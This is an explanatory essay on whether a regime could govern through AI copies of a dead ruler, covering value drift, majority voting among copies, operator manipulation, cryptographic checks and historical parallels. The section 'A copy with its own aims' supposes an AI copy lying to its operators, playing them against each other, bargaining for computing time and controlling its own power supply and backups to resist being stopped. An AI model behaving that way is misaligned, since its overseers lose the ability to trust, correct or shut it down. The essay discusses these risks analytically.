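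Unlike a small network, a language model can always answer a question of a type it has never seen. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of Peng and colleagues' study, found that on questions outside their data, the AI twins were about as accurate as a conventional statistical program that had learned from around 75 other people's answers. That is useful if nobody has answered the question before. But since a person's own file added so little, the model was relying mostly on knowledge of people in general when it answered new questions.

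*Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, from Asia Research News, reports a higher score for an AI agent that plans future medical care. Fifteen people told the agent what mattered to them, worked through five increasingly difficult scenarios, from a treatable infection to terminal illness and family conflict, and agreed with the agent in 86.7 percent of decisions. The group was small, and participants could adjust their stated preferences between rounds, so some of the agreement may have come from people correcting the agent or changing their own minds. A ruler testing a copy could likewise come to agree with it because its arguments were persuasive.

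Nobody can ask a dead ruler whether the copy got a new question right. Earp and colleagues suggest a partial solution for patients. Researchers would study people who are close to losing the ability to decide, and compare what they say with predictions made from their older data. Engineers could do something similar by building a copy from a ruler's first twenty years in power and testing it on decisions from the next ten. This test would be harder and more informative than one using decisions held back at random, because the world and the ruler would have changed.

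### Which version of the ruler?

In 1950 Mao sent troops to fight the Americans in Korea, and in 1972 he welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing. A perfect copy of Mao made in 1950 might have refused to meet Nixon, and someone would have to decide whether the copy was unfaithful to Mao or accurately reflected his younger self.

Patients change their minds too. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share who had changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked. This is partly because asking more often gives more chances to catch a change, but the changes also followed shifts in patients' health, mood and understanding of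 their illness.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting what someone thinks now about a future condition from predicting what the person they become will think. For a patient, the two may be months apart. For a ruler's copy they could be a century apart, and the regime would have at least three versions to choose from:

- The ruler at death is the most recent version, and the one whose wishes a will would normally express. But this version may have been ill, isolated or frightened, and long-serving autocrats tend to become more repressive towards the end.
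- The ruler at the height of power may be the version that supporters admire. Someone has to choose the year, though, and people who want a war will probably choose a different year from people who want peace.
- The ruler as he or she would have become is closest to what people usually mean when they ask what a dead leader would do today. But it depends on decades of experience that the ruler never had, and nobody can check the answer.

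A frozen copy, which starts from the same state each time, suits the first two versions, but its knowledge of the world it has to judge goes out of date. A learning copy keeps up, and might be an attempt at the third version, but its values may drift. Even the words the ruler used to express a goal can lose their meaning. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an AI has to define most goals using other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals if those concepts change. Suppose a ruler's highest aim was to protect the workers, and AI systems later do nearly all the work. One copy might conclude that the workers are now the AI systems and another that they are the people who lost their jobs, and the ruler's speeches would not show which copy had drifted.

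Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs that new information has caused drift and not just a reasonable change of opinion:

- The copy now contradicts values that the original stated clearly.
- A less-informed version, given a short but accurate summary of the copy's reasoning, is confident that the copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The copy's judgement depends on something irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

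These signs could reveal a copy that had gone badly wrong, but they could also count against changes that the living ruler really made. If a copy of Mao as he was in 1950 had been given a brief, accurate account of his older self's friendly meeting with an American president, it might well have concluded that the older man had betrayed the revolution. A regime that relies on the less-informed copy's verdict is choosing to preserve the ruler's earlier views, even if the ruler would have outgrown them.

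### Restarting the copy for each question

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes combining a frozen copy's stability with up-to-date knowledge by starting an unchanged copy afresh for every difficult or important question. The copy learns only what it needs to judge that question, answers and then shuts down. What it learned is discarded, so drift can't build up from one decision to the next. AI systems doing routine work would try to do whatever this process would recommend, and would ask a copy when they weren't sure.

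This works best soon after the ruler's death. A copy asked about the river strip after six months would need a map and a report on the neighbour's army. After sixty years it would also need to learn about new countries, weapons, treaties and perhaps forms of life, and to come to terms with being a copy of someone long dead. If catching up took months of study, the restarted copy would become a learning copy, with some of the same risk of drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the information a copy needs to make a judgement could itself cause drift or ambiguity.

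Whoever writes the briefing also shapes the answer, even without meaning to. A briefing on the river dispute that opens with foreign police on the farmland may lead to a different decision from one that opens with the flood, even if both are accurate. A living ruler has some protection because he or she remembers other events, has other sources and may know which adviser exaggerates. A newly restarted copy knows nothing about the present except what the briefing contains.

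The proposed remedy is to start several copies and brief each one with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies can advise on how to brief further copies, then compare their conclusions, debate them and take a majority vote. If the order of the evidence affected their conclusions, the disagreement would show it. But if all the briefings come from the same reports and leave out the same fact, no copy will know to ask about it.

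Debate among copies could correct one that had misread a treaty, but it can't provide evidence about the ruler that none of them has. It might also make the decision less faithful to the ruler. If a ruler often acted on impulse and regretted it, copies that deliberated for a week might choose more wisely than the ruler would have.

### What voting can correct

Suppose a copy makes the same decision the ruler would have made 90 percent of the time, which is much better than relatives do at predicting patients' choices. If the decisions are equally difficult and independent of one another, the copy has about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of matching the ruler on 50 decisions in a row. On average it would diverge five times in those 50, and it would more likely than not diverge at least once in the first seven. To have a 95 percent chance of matching the ruler on all 50, it would have to agree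 99.9 percent of the time.

Some divergence is harmless, and living people don't always repeat their own answers either. But decisions of state usually depend on earlier ones, so one early divergence can make later ones more likely. If a copy starts a war that the ruler would have avoided, it must then decide how to fight it, and the ruler's record may contain nothing about a war like that.

Voting helps a great deal if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose nine copies each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong, which would make the majority wrong, is about 0.09 percent. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single copy. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which all nine copies are wrong together on 5 percent of questions and their other errors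 are independent.

| | Chance that a decision is wrong | Chance of no wrong decision in 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 10% | 0.5% |
| Nine copies, independent errors | 0.09% | 96% |
| Nine copies, half of each copy's errors shared | 5% | 8% |
| Nine copies, all errors shared | 10% | 0.5% |

Copies of the same ruler would probably share many errors. Language models generate words partly at random, so nine runs may differ in small ways that a vote can average out. But all nine would have the same weights and the same gaps in their records. Nine copies of model A would all vote to fight for the river strip, even though nine copies of model B would all vote to give it up. *Who Gets the Kidney?* warns that repeated answers from one model don't reproduce the variety of people's views.

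Copies that average 90 percent accuracy can also be much less accurate on new questions. If each copy has a 40 percent chance of being right about a particular question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine copies has only a 27 percent chance of being right. Voting makes the result worse here because each copy is more likely to be wrong than right.

Error correction in the computer's memory doesn't solve this problem, because it only keeps the stored data unchanged. If the engineers built model A but the ruler followed model B's rule, perfect storage would preserve the wrong model for as long as the regime lasted.

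A regime could reduce shared errors by having separate teams build copies using different methods and different parts of the archive. When these copies disagreed, officials would at least know that the record didn't settle the question. For unresolved cases, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests choosing an option that may not be the best but is definitely not catastrophic. In the river dispute, that might mean sending diplomats instead of troops. But the dead ruler might have considered the loss of any land a catastrophe, and if the copies can't agree on that either, the decision is made by whoever chooses the safe option, not by the ruler.

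## Who would control what the copy says?

If copies disagree and an official picks the safest option, it is at least clear that the official made the decision. But an operator could also decide the outcome without anyone else noticing. The operator chooses what goes into a copy, what to ask it and what to do with the answer, and can use any of these choices to change an order without falsifying what the copy said.

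### Seven ways to change one order

In the river strip example, suppose the answers from a persona of the ruler vary between runs. With the full archive and a neutral briefing, it orders the army to retake the strip in 55 percent of runs, goes to arbitration in 35 percent and drops the matter in 10 percent. The operator wants arbitration. Any of the steps in this table could produce that answer, and the operator could give a plausible justification for each.

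| Point of control | What the operator does | The excuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source material | Removes the speeches about never giving up land, but keeps the treaty that gave some away | Speechwriters wrote the speeches |
| Base model | Moves the persona to a newer model that its developers trained to favour negotiation | The old model is out of date |
| Instructions | Tells the model to answer as the ruler in the last year of life, when the ruler was tired of war | A will normally expresses a person's latest wishes |
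| Updates | Fine-tunes the persona on recent reports of how many soldiers drones kill | The ruler would have read them |
| Choice of question | Asks only which arbitrator the country should propose | The foreign ministry needs a name |
| Choice among answers | Runs the persona until it orders arbitration | The earlier answers contained mistakes |
| Publication | Releases the sentence offering talks, but not the one sending troops first | Troop movements are secret |

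An operator who wanted war could use the same methods to push for it. Either way, every published word would come from the official persona.

An operator can choose among answers with very little effort. If the runs are independent, five runs have an 88 percent chance of including at least one order for arbitration. Even the least likely answer, letting the matter pass, has a 90 percent chance of turning up within 22 runs. Even an honest operator could end up selecting answers this way. Models make mistakes, so it is reasonable to run one again when an answer looks odd, and answers the operator dislikes will probably look odd more often.

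The operator leaves even less evidence by not asking the copy a question. If nobody tells the copy about the flood, it gives no order, and living officials can do what they like about the strip.

With a preference model, the operator also writes the list of options the model can choose from. An emulation's memories would be harder to edit than an archive, but it would still depend on the operator for news. Starting a fresh copy for every important question, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, would also help a dishonest operator, who could repeat a question until a copy gave the answer they wanted. A living ruler would want to know why the same question kept coming back, but a restarted copy wouldn't remember having been asked before.

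### The personas of Zhang Xuefeng

A regime could ban some of these steps, for example by fixing the persona's instructions in law. It could hardly ban updates, because without them the copy would soon know too little about the world to be useful. The same problem has come up with personas of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser who helped families choose universities and subjects after the national entrance exam. Within weeks of his death on 24 March 2026, independent developers released unofficial personas of him. Some were sets of instructions based on his books, interviews and speeches, and others were models fine-tuned on transcripts of his broadcasts.

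In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied what people wrote about these personas on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Their six searches returned 472 different posts, and they kept the 115 that were directly about personas of Zhang. They also analysed the comments, 917 of which contained text.

Several commenters asked how anyone would keep the advice up to date. One expected it to be obsolete within "one or two years", and others pointed to changing admissions policies. Another argued that even the living Zhang would have been no use if he had just repeated last year's advice. Some of his knowledge also came from contacts and experience that might never have been recorded publicly.

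The developer of one fine-tuned model proposed updating it by collecting other people's experiences and opinions, rewriting them as training material in Zhang's style, and continuing to fine-tune. Users would then get other people's opinions under Zhang's name. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that keeping a persona current puts living people in control of what the dead person appears to recommend. They add that a living adviser can explain a change of mind, but someone else has to explain a change in the persona, and that person's authority to speak for the adviser may be disputed.

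The posts also show other kinds of control. One user got answers that differed from published demonstrations and thought the underlying model was partly responsible. Another felt that the persona just repeated the user's own inclination in Zhang's style. Similarly, an operator who hinted at a preferred policy might get it back as an order from the ruler. Four more posts, outside the main 115, warned about videos in which an AI Zhang predicted the exam's essay topics. Predicting topics was a different job from advising on admissions, and Zhang could not refuse it.

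The most detailed report of real use came from a student's older sibling, who bought nearly 600 scanned pages of admissions plans and past records. The sibling used the coding agent Codex to extract the data, and a persona of Zhang to suggest how to weigh tuition fees, job prospects and the cost of a wrong choice. This turned up courses that the family had not considered. But the data contained errors, so people had to check it. The family also had to judge which courses suited the student, and the student made the final choice. One advertisement promised a personal consultation with Zhang but then said that the seller only provided installation. A government that consulted a ruler's persona would also need officials to prepare the records and check the results, which would give them many chances to influence the decision.

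People also disagreed about whether anyone should do this. Supporters said a free tool helped families who couldn't afford an adviser, and one thought it fit Zhang's commitments. Opponents asked who had the right to assume his consent, and one worried that listeners would accept statements he would never have made.

The study can't show how common these opinions are, because seven discussions supplied 591 of the 773 top-level comments and one researcher interpreted the Chinese posts. It also didn't test whether an update changed a persona's advice. The argument about control doesn't depend on either point, since someone has to supply the new material. A family can compare several personas of Zhang or ignore them all, but people might not be able to do that with a ruler's official copy.

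A ruler, unlike Zhang, could approve the first version of the copy. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that consent at this stage doesn't settle what happens when the model changes or control passes to someone else. The paper examines the public documents of 93 products, mostly AI or online memorials to dead people and pets, along with tools for imitating people. Information about consent or authority was thin for 82 of them, and so was information about how to object. The companies may have private rules that the audit didn't cover. A ruler could write much better rules, but would have to rely on other people to follow them.

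### The First Emperor's last orders

The best-known story of courtiers taking over a dead ruler's orders concerns Qin Shi Huang, the First Emperor of China. The main source is the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later. In his account, translated as *The Emperor Dies, a State Secret*, the emperor fell ill in 210 BCE while touring his empire. He wrote a letter under his seal telling his son Fusu to come to the capital for the funeral. The eunuch Zhao Gao, who was in charge of the seals, never gave it to a messenger.

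When the emperor died, his chancellor Li Si kept the death secret because he feared the princes or others would cause trouble. The coffin travelled in a covered carriage. Trusted eunuchs brought meals and official reports to it as usual, and issued imperial orders from inside. Only Li Si, Zhao Gao, five or six eunuchs and the emperor's favourite son, Huhai, knew he was dead.

*The Qin Dynasty* (Eno, 2010) recounts that Li Si, Zhao Gao and Huhai then forged a letter in which the emperor ordered Fusu and the general Meng Tian to kill themselves, and an edict making Huhai the heir. Meng Tian was suspicious and urged Fusu to ask the emperor for confirmation. Fusu replied that a son could not question his father's order to die, and killed himself. According to the Chinese Text Project's *Biographies of Meng Tian*, the general asked for confirmation, and the envoys had him arrested. He later took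 poison, and Huhai became the Second Emperor.

The First Emperor had made such a plot easier. Two years earlier he had begun hiding his movements because a scholar told him this would help him obtain an elixir of long life. After someone leaked one of his remarks, he killed everyone who had been nearby when he made it, and from then on nobody knew where he would go next.

An earlier forgery had failed. According to Sima Qian's *The Grand Scribe's Records* (1994 translation), a marquis named Lao Ai used the royal seal in 238 BCE on an order to raise troops for a revolt. The future First Emperor, then king of Qin, found out and sent an army that defeated him. He was alive to disown that order, but by the time Fusu received a forged one in 210 BCE, he was dead and nobody else could disown it.

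There are good reasons to doubt the story of the forged succession. *Framing the Qin collapse* (Tong, 2021) discusses the *Zhao Zheng shu*, a bamboo manuscript in which Huhai is the legitimate heir, probably composed before Sima Qian's history. Other early writers didn't question Huhai's right to the throne either. Tong also argues that Sima Qian and his father reworked their sources to support their own explanation of why the dynasty fell.

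Looters took the manuscript from a tomb, so most of its archaeological context is lost. Some scholars suspect that the collection it belongs to includes forgeries, although examination of the published manuscripts supports their authenticity. Tao Yang (2024), in *A new textual study of the Han Bamboo Manuscript*, reads it as a veiled comment on a later emperor's plan to replace his own heir, so it may not be a neutral record. It is also unclear how Sima Qian could have known what a handful of conspirators did in secret, since Li Si, Zhao Gao and Huhai were all dead within about three years.

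So the story is weak evidence of what happened in 210 BCE, but it still clearly illustrates how someone could misuse a genuine seal. The operators of a copy would have an easier task than the conspirators, because everyone would already know that the ruler was dead. The operators would only have to hide how they had obtained the order.

### What signatures, logs and custodians prove

Meng Tian wanted proof that the order was genuine, and a digital signature could have given him much better proof than a seal. Software makes the signature by using a secret key to calculate a code from the order. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one word of the order has changed. The signature can also cover the question and fingerprints of the copy's weights and instructions. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does.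 Some chips can also certify which program they ran. A general could then be fairly sure that the official copy had issued this exact order in reply to that question.

But the signature shows which system issued the order, not whether the dead ruler would have given it. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar distinction about C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, which can verify the content's origin but not the truth of its claims. An operator who picked the tenth answer would still get a valid signature. So would one who changed the weights, if the keyholder had approved the change.

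To stop one person from controlling what the copy says, the regime could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among five parties, so that any three could unlock them together, but no fewer. If the system worked as designed, an order from the copy would prove that at least three parties had agreed to run it, but not that they had acted honestly. Any three could also silence the copy by refusing. Ordinary computers have to decrypt the weights to use them, so whoever controls the machine may be able to keep a full set of them. Dividing the key also wouldn't protect against someone training the model to be secretly loyal to one person before the parties received it.

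A public log of questions and answers would make it harder for the operator to choose among answers. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who has kept the latest fingerprint can tell if the operator later deletes or rewrites an earlier entry. Secret military orders could be logged as fingerprints, with the text published later. The log proves that its entries haven't changed, but not that it includes every run. An operator with a private copy of the weights could try fifty versions of a question, find one that reliably gets the preferred answer, and put only that version to the official copy, so the log would contain only that question and the official copy's genuine answer.

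Rival custodians could catch some slanted briefings. The army, the ruling party and the ruler's family might each hold a complete copy and brief it separately. If all three copies ordered arbitration, one group's slanted briefing probably didn't decide the matter, though the copies might share the same mistake about the ruler, or the groups might have agreed on the result beforehand. If the copies disagreed, each group would have an apparently genuine order from the ruler, and the army's copy might order the arrest of the party's custodians. Rival copies could then give the army and the party a reason to fight, without the living ruler who used to settle their quarrels.

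The measures work better together because dividing the key makes private rehearsals harder, which makes the log more informative. But someone would still need the power to approve updates, and officials would have to be willing and able to refuse an order that failed a check. In Sima Qian's story, Fusu wouldn't check the order he received, and Meng Tian was imprisoned for trying to check it.

### A copy with its own aims

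A copy might resist manipulation. An emulation of a successful dictator would in effect be an experienced politician who had spent decades detecting plots. It might notice that its briefings were one-sided and refuse to answer until it could question other officials. It could also lie to its operators, play them off against each other, or offer to support them in return for more computing time and a say in who briefed it.

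The copy's bargaining power would depend heavily on how it reached the public. If it spoke live to millions of people every week, it could tell them that its operators were censoring it, and switching it off mid-sentence would tend to confirm this. If the public received its orders only as written statements from the operators, it could complain about censorship only to the operators themselves. Operators who owed their positions to the copy would also have to be careful, because rivals might remove them if it stopped endorsing them.

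The operators would have strong advantages too. The copy would need electricity, replacement chips and engineers, and probably couldn't supply them without help. The operators could pause it, cut off its news or restore it to an earlier state. They could also rehearse a negotiation by trying different threats and promises on successive runs of the copy until something worked, then use that approach on the copy that appeared in public.

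A persona might have no lasting aims, and then there would be little basis for bargaining with it. But a capable AI system might have picked up aims in training that neither the ruler nor the operator held. It could then use the ruler's name for its own purposes and might deceive the operator.

Even honest operators might not be able to tell whether the copy was working properly. If it refused to approve a treaty, it might be doing so because the ruler would have refused, because the model was faulty, or because it was pursuing some other aim. The refusal could look the same in each case, and the operators would be tempted to call it a fault and retrain the copy until it agreed. But if they never corrected the copy, a real fault could affect its orders for years. A ruler might try to prevent abuse by giving the copy control of its own power supply and backups. That would weaken the operators,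 but it would also make a bad copy much harder to stop.

### A rival to the living ruler

A ruler can test and correct a persona or preference model only if it runs while the ruler is alive. This brings back part of the crown-prince problem, even if the copy has no ambition.

A working copy could make the ruler easier to replace. Generals and ministers have less to fear from removing an ageing autocrat if they already control a copy that seems likely to continue the same policies. They could say that the ruler was ill, keep the ruler out of sight, and issue orders in the ruler's own voice. The better the copy had done in tests, the more convincing the deception would be.

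The ruler could publicly disown the copy, much as the king of Qin dealt with Lao Ai's forged order. But suppose the ruler had told officials for five years that the copy was accurate, and then changed policy on the neighbouring state. Officials who disliked the change could point out that the copy still supported the old policy, and suggest that the ruler was tired, confused or under someone's influence. They could cite the copy's test record to support their case, even though the copy reflected the ruler's earlier views.

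Plotters could also use a good enough copy to gather information and rehearse a coup. They could ask it which minister the ruler trusted least, or how the ruler would react if a particular regiment moved towards the capital. Even a loyal security chief might want to ask it whether the ruler planned to arrest him.

A ruler could reduce these risks by keeping the copy's weights locked away, allowing tests only on past decisions, and announcing that no order from the copy counted while the ruler was alive. These precautions would make it harder to prepare for the handover, because the engineers would have fewer chances to find mistakes and the generals would have no experience of working with the copy when its first real order arrived.

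## Have officials and subjects obeyed a dead or unseen ruler?

A general who received the first order from an AI copy of a dead ruler would have to guess what the other generals would do. The regime could easily punish a general who refused while the others obeyed, but if the others deserted, a new government might treat a general who obeyed as the old regime's last defender. Each official therefore does better by siding with whoever the others will support, whatever they think of the copy. Nobody has to obey the existing AI chatbots of dead leaders, but people have often taken orders given in the name of a ruler who was dead, ill or out of sight.

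### Guessing what the others will do

Suppose a former defence minister tries to take over from the copy, and every official has to choose a side. The table shows how each choice turns out for one official. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | The copy's rule holds | The copy's rule collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the copy | 1 | −4 |
| Join the minister | −2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the copy's rule holds, obeying is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, and joining the minister is worth −2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 3p. The two are equal when 8p = 5, so the official does better to obey only if p is above 62.5 percent. If p is 60 percent, the official does better to desert, even though the copy's rule will probably hold.

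But p depends mostly on how many officials obey, and each official does what he expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The copy's rule can hold or collapse with the same officials and the same payoffs, depending on whether they expect each other to obey or desert.

The threshold also depends on how harshly the regime punishes deserters. If the penalty for joining the minister too early were 10 instead of 2, officials would obey when they were more than 31 percent sure. If there were no penalty, they would need to be 83 percent sure.

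Doubt about whether an order is genuine lowers p. Suppose officials think the copy's rule has a 90 percent chance of holding if its latest order is genuine, but only 20 percent if the order is forged, because forgeries tend to be discovered. If they are 80 percent sure the order is genuine, p is 76 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20) and they obey. If they are only 50 percent sure, p is 55 percent and they desert. They need to be about 61 percent sure to obey.

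Doubt about an order weakens obedience much more when it is public. An official who privately notices an odd phrase in an order may still obey it because he expects everyone else to. But if a television station shows that the recording was spliced, every official becomes less confident at once, and each knows that the others have seen the broadcast too. Even a general who has checked the digital signature and is certain that the order is genuine may then desert, because the others probably will.

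The same logic can keep officials obeying a copy even when they all know that an operator picks its answers, as long as each expects the others to obey. The example leaves out loyalty and faith, which can make people obey even when it hurts their interests. It also leaves out a common third choice, staying at home and waiting to see who wins.

### The royal mummies of the Incas

The Incas ruled much of western South America from Cuzco, in what is now Peru, for about a century before the Spanish invaded in 1532. A new emperor inherited the office, the army and the right to demand labour, but the dead emperor kept his own palaces, farmland and servants. A group of the dead emperor's other descendants, called a *panaqa*, looked after his mummy and lived off his estate. Attendants spoke for the mummy, and the *panaqa* dressed it, burned food for it and carried it to the main square for festivals,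 where it sat with other dead emperors.

Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of the Spanish commander, described how attendants spoke for a dead Inca lord. An Inca captain wanted to marry a woman from the lord's household, and Pizarro went along to support the request. He expected to meet a living man but found a mummy with a man and a woman sitting beside it. The two looked at each other and then told him that their lord agreed.

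The descendants gained by keeping an estate that would otherwise have gone to the new emperor. Other noble families also had a reason to respect the arrangement. A family that publicly doubted whether another family's ancestor had really spoken would have encouraged doubts about its own. Even the reigning emperor's children could expect to live one day on the estate kept for his mummy.

Pachacuti, traditionally credited with building the Inca empire, died around 1471 by the usual dating. His descendants were still hiding his mummy when the Spanish magistrate Polo de Ondegardo found it in 1559. The mummy therefore had attendants for nearly ninety years after his death, including more than twenty years under Spanish rule.

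The mummies had authority over their own property and households, and people consulted them for advice, but a living emperor commanded the armies. Huascar, one of the last emperors, tried to limit even the authority the mummies had. According to Pizarro, he complained that the dead had the best of everything in the kingdom, and threatened to bury them and take what they owned. This turned many nobles against him during a civil war with his half-brother Atahualpa. When Atahualpa's generals captured Cuzco, they burned the mummy of Topa Inca, apparently because they saw it as a political asset, and killed many of his descendants, who had supported Huascar.

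Nearly all the written evidence comes from Spaniards. Their Inca informants often belonged to these families and had land claims to defend, so they may have exaggerated the mummies' authority.

### Kim Il Sung's last instructions

North Korea has gone furthest in keeping a dead ruler in office. Kim Il Sung, its founder, died on 8 July 1994. His son Kim Jong Il already commanded the army, but spent the next three years in official mourning without taking his father's titles. He governed in the name of his father's instructions, a practice known as *yuhun tongchi*, or rule by the teachings of the deceased. He became head of the ruling party in 1997. In 1998 a new constitution named Kim Il Sung the country's eternal president, so nobody else could hold the post, and Kim Jong Il ruled as chairman of the National Defence Commission. After Kim Jong Il died in 2011, the party made him its eternal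 general secretary, and his son Kim Jong Un took a new title.

Kim Jong Il decided what his father's instructions required and gained the most from them. In June 2005 he told a visiting South Korean minister that his father's dying wish had been a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon sixteen months later. In March 2018, after six nuclear tests, Kim Jong Un told Xi Jinping much the same about the dead leaders' wishes.

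A successor could also abandon the founder's wishes. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un gave up the goal of peaceful reunification with the South, which his grandfather Kim Il Sung had championed for decades, and had a monument to his grandfather's proposals torn down. Officials accepted the change even though the dead Kim Il Sung was still formally their president.

It is hard to say how much the dead father's name added to the son's authority. Kim Il Sung presented Kim Jong Il as his heir in 1980, fourteen years before he died, so officials had time to get used to the idea and to see what happened to people who resisted it. They would probably have obeyed Kim Jong Il under his own name as well. Still, no rival emerged during the years of mourning, even though a famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Claiming to follow the founder may have helped, because challenging the son would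 have seemed like challenging the father too.

### The video of Ali Bongo

In October 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke while visiting Saudi Arabia. The government said little about his condition. In his absence the Constitutional Court added a provision for a president's temporary unavailability, which let the vice-president chair a cabinet meeting. Bongo's chief of staff, Brice Laccruche Alihanga, also became very powerful.

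At New Year 2019, Gabonese television showed a short recorded address by the president. His face looked stiff and he rarely blinked, and a political opponent called the video a deepfake, a fake made with AI. On 7 January, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called on people to rise up, but few did. Loyal forces retook the station within hours, killed two of the group and arrested its leader.

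The digital forensics specialist Hany Farid told Mother Jones that something about the video looked wrong, but that he couldn't be sure it was fake. Later forensic tests, including some for The Washington Post, found no sign of manipulation, and a stroke could explain the president's odd appearance. The video was probably real, but that made little difference for a few days, because the government had told people so little for so long that many were ready to believe the worst.

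The soldiers complained in their statement that the address had strengthened doubts about whether Bongo could still do his job. They did not rely on the deepfake theory, and a genuine video of a sick man might have strengthened the same doubts. The doubts were also public, as the coordination example requires. But the soldiers had no well-known figure for officials to support, and other units had little reason to think the revolt would succeed.

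Bongo returned home, appeared in public again and governed for more than four years. Unlike a dead ruler, he could take back the power that others had gained while he was away, and by the end of 2019 Laccruche Alihanga was in prison on corruption charges. The commander of Bongo's own guard still overthrew him in August 2023. The new military government accused Bongo's son and several aides of crimes that included forging Bongo's signature. The son denied the charges against him.

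### Authority that belongs to an office

Officials also obey rulers they have never met, because they accept the authority of the office. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber explained how this can grow out of loyalty to one person. He called authority charismatic when it depends on followers' belief that their leader has extraordinary gifts. Such authority is unstable because the leader has to keep proving those gifts through success, and because the leader's death leaves followers without the person they were loyal to.

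Weber thought that the followers then try to make the arrangement permanent, partly because their own positions and incomes depend on it. They can look for a successor with the right signs, as Tibetan monks look for a new Dalai Lama. They can consult an oracle, or accept the choice of the leader or the leader's staff. They can decide that the leader's gifts run in the family, as North Korea's leaders have. Or they can attach the authority to an office, which passes to each new holder through a ceremony. For example, a Catholic priest's sacraments are valid even if he is a bad man, because they depend on his ordination.

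A regime could use a copy to try to avoid this change by keeping the original leader for ever. But on Weber's account the copy would have to keep succeeding, and a lost war could destroy its authority as it would a living leader's. The regime could instead set up a formal office for consulting the copy, with rules about who may question it and who announces its answers. Officials would then obey because the answers had come through the proper procedure, and they would care less whether the copy resembled the ruler. This would be more stable, but a living president or committee could fill such an office too.

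Iran made a change of this kind in 1989, when it dropped the requirement that its supreme leader hold the highest clerical rank. Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had held both the office and that rank, and had great personal prestige. According to Phenomenal World (2026), the change made it easier for Ali Khamenei to succeed him. Khamenei initially lacked Khomeini's authority and spent years building his own. Khamenei's son Mojtaba has had to start with little more than the office. The analyst Alex Vatanka, in RFE/RL's *What Mojtaba Khamenei’s Absence From Father’s Funeral Reveals About New Islamic Republic*, says that Mojtaba can inherit "the office, but not his father's authority".

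### Iran's unseen supreme leader

US and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and the Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba as supreme leader in early March, as Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) recounts. Mojtaba Khamenei was 56, had never held public office, and had been wounded in the strike that killed his father. A news anchor read out his first message to the nation on 12 March, according to NDTV's *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in December that television presenters were still reading out his messages.

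There is no good evidence that he is dead, and the suspicions about AI concern pictures and videos of him, not a program that governs in his place. His case shows how a state can work when people have very little proof that their ruler is present.

On 5 December 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, confirmed that he had still never met the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) adds that they had not spoken by phone either. Araghchi said this didn't matter and, according to Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), described a leader "in full control of everything" who stays hidden for security reasons, receives reports and sends instructions. The security risk is real, given how Khamenei's father died.

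Others say that someone else speaks for him. In July the Saudi broadcaster Al Hadath quoted an anonymous Israeli defence source, who claimed that Khamenei had left Iran and that Ahmad Vahidi and other senior officers of the Revolutionary Guards were drafting his statements. The Guards are the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The claim is weak evidence because the source is unnamed and from a country at war with Iran. US intelligence believes that Khamenei plays a prominent part in war strategy and peace talks, according to RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0*.

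The accounts of who has met him also conflict. State media reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian met him for several hours in May and again in late July, but in August the opposition site IranWire, citing two sources close to the government, reported that no member of the government had met him since the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*, Pezeshkian described his contacts with Khamenei in July as "increasing day by day", but a couple of weeks later called communication "very difficult". In October the judiciary announced that its chief had also met Khamenei, but gave no date or place and released no pictures.

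In August, an attempt to reassure people seems to have made the doubts worse. The semi-official news agency Mehr released a 12-second clip of Khamenei sitting on a carpet among a group of men, with religious chanting over whatever he was saying. IsraelInfo (2026), a Russian-language news site in Israel, reports that Mehr's social media accounts presented the clip as new, while its Persian website called it a little-known video of a class. Jason Brodsky, who works for an American group that campaigns against the Iranian government, identified it as pre-war footage that had circulated in March. Iranians online recognised it as footage of Khamenei's old lectures in the city of Qom. IsraelInfo also mentions an earlier video, which experts thought was AI-generated, showing Khamenei in what looked like a military headquarters.

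A government that shows old footage as new gives people a reason to doubt its next video, even if that one is real. But the clip didn't lead to a visible revolt. People already knew their leader was out of sight, so officials learned little from the clip about whether their colleagues would go on obeying.

### What did the leader want?

The messages have caused open disputes about what Khamenei wants. In June, Iranian media published one about a memorandum of understanding with the United States. Radio Farda, RFE/RL's Persian service, reported that the message's author had held "another view" on signing the memorandum and now considered President Pezeshkian responsible for it. Pezeshkian promised to follow the leader's orders.

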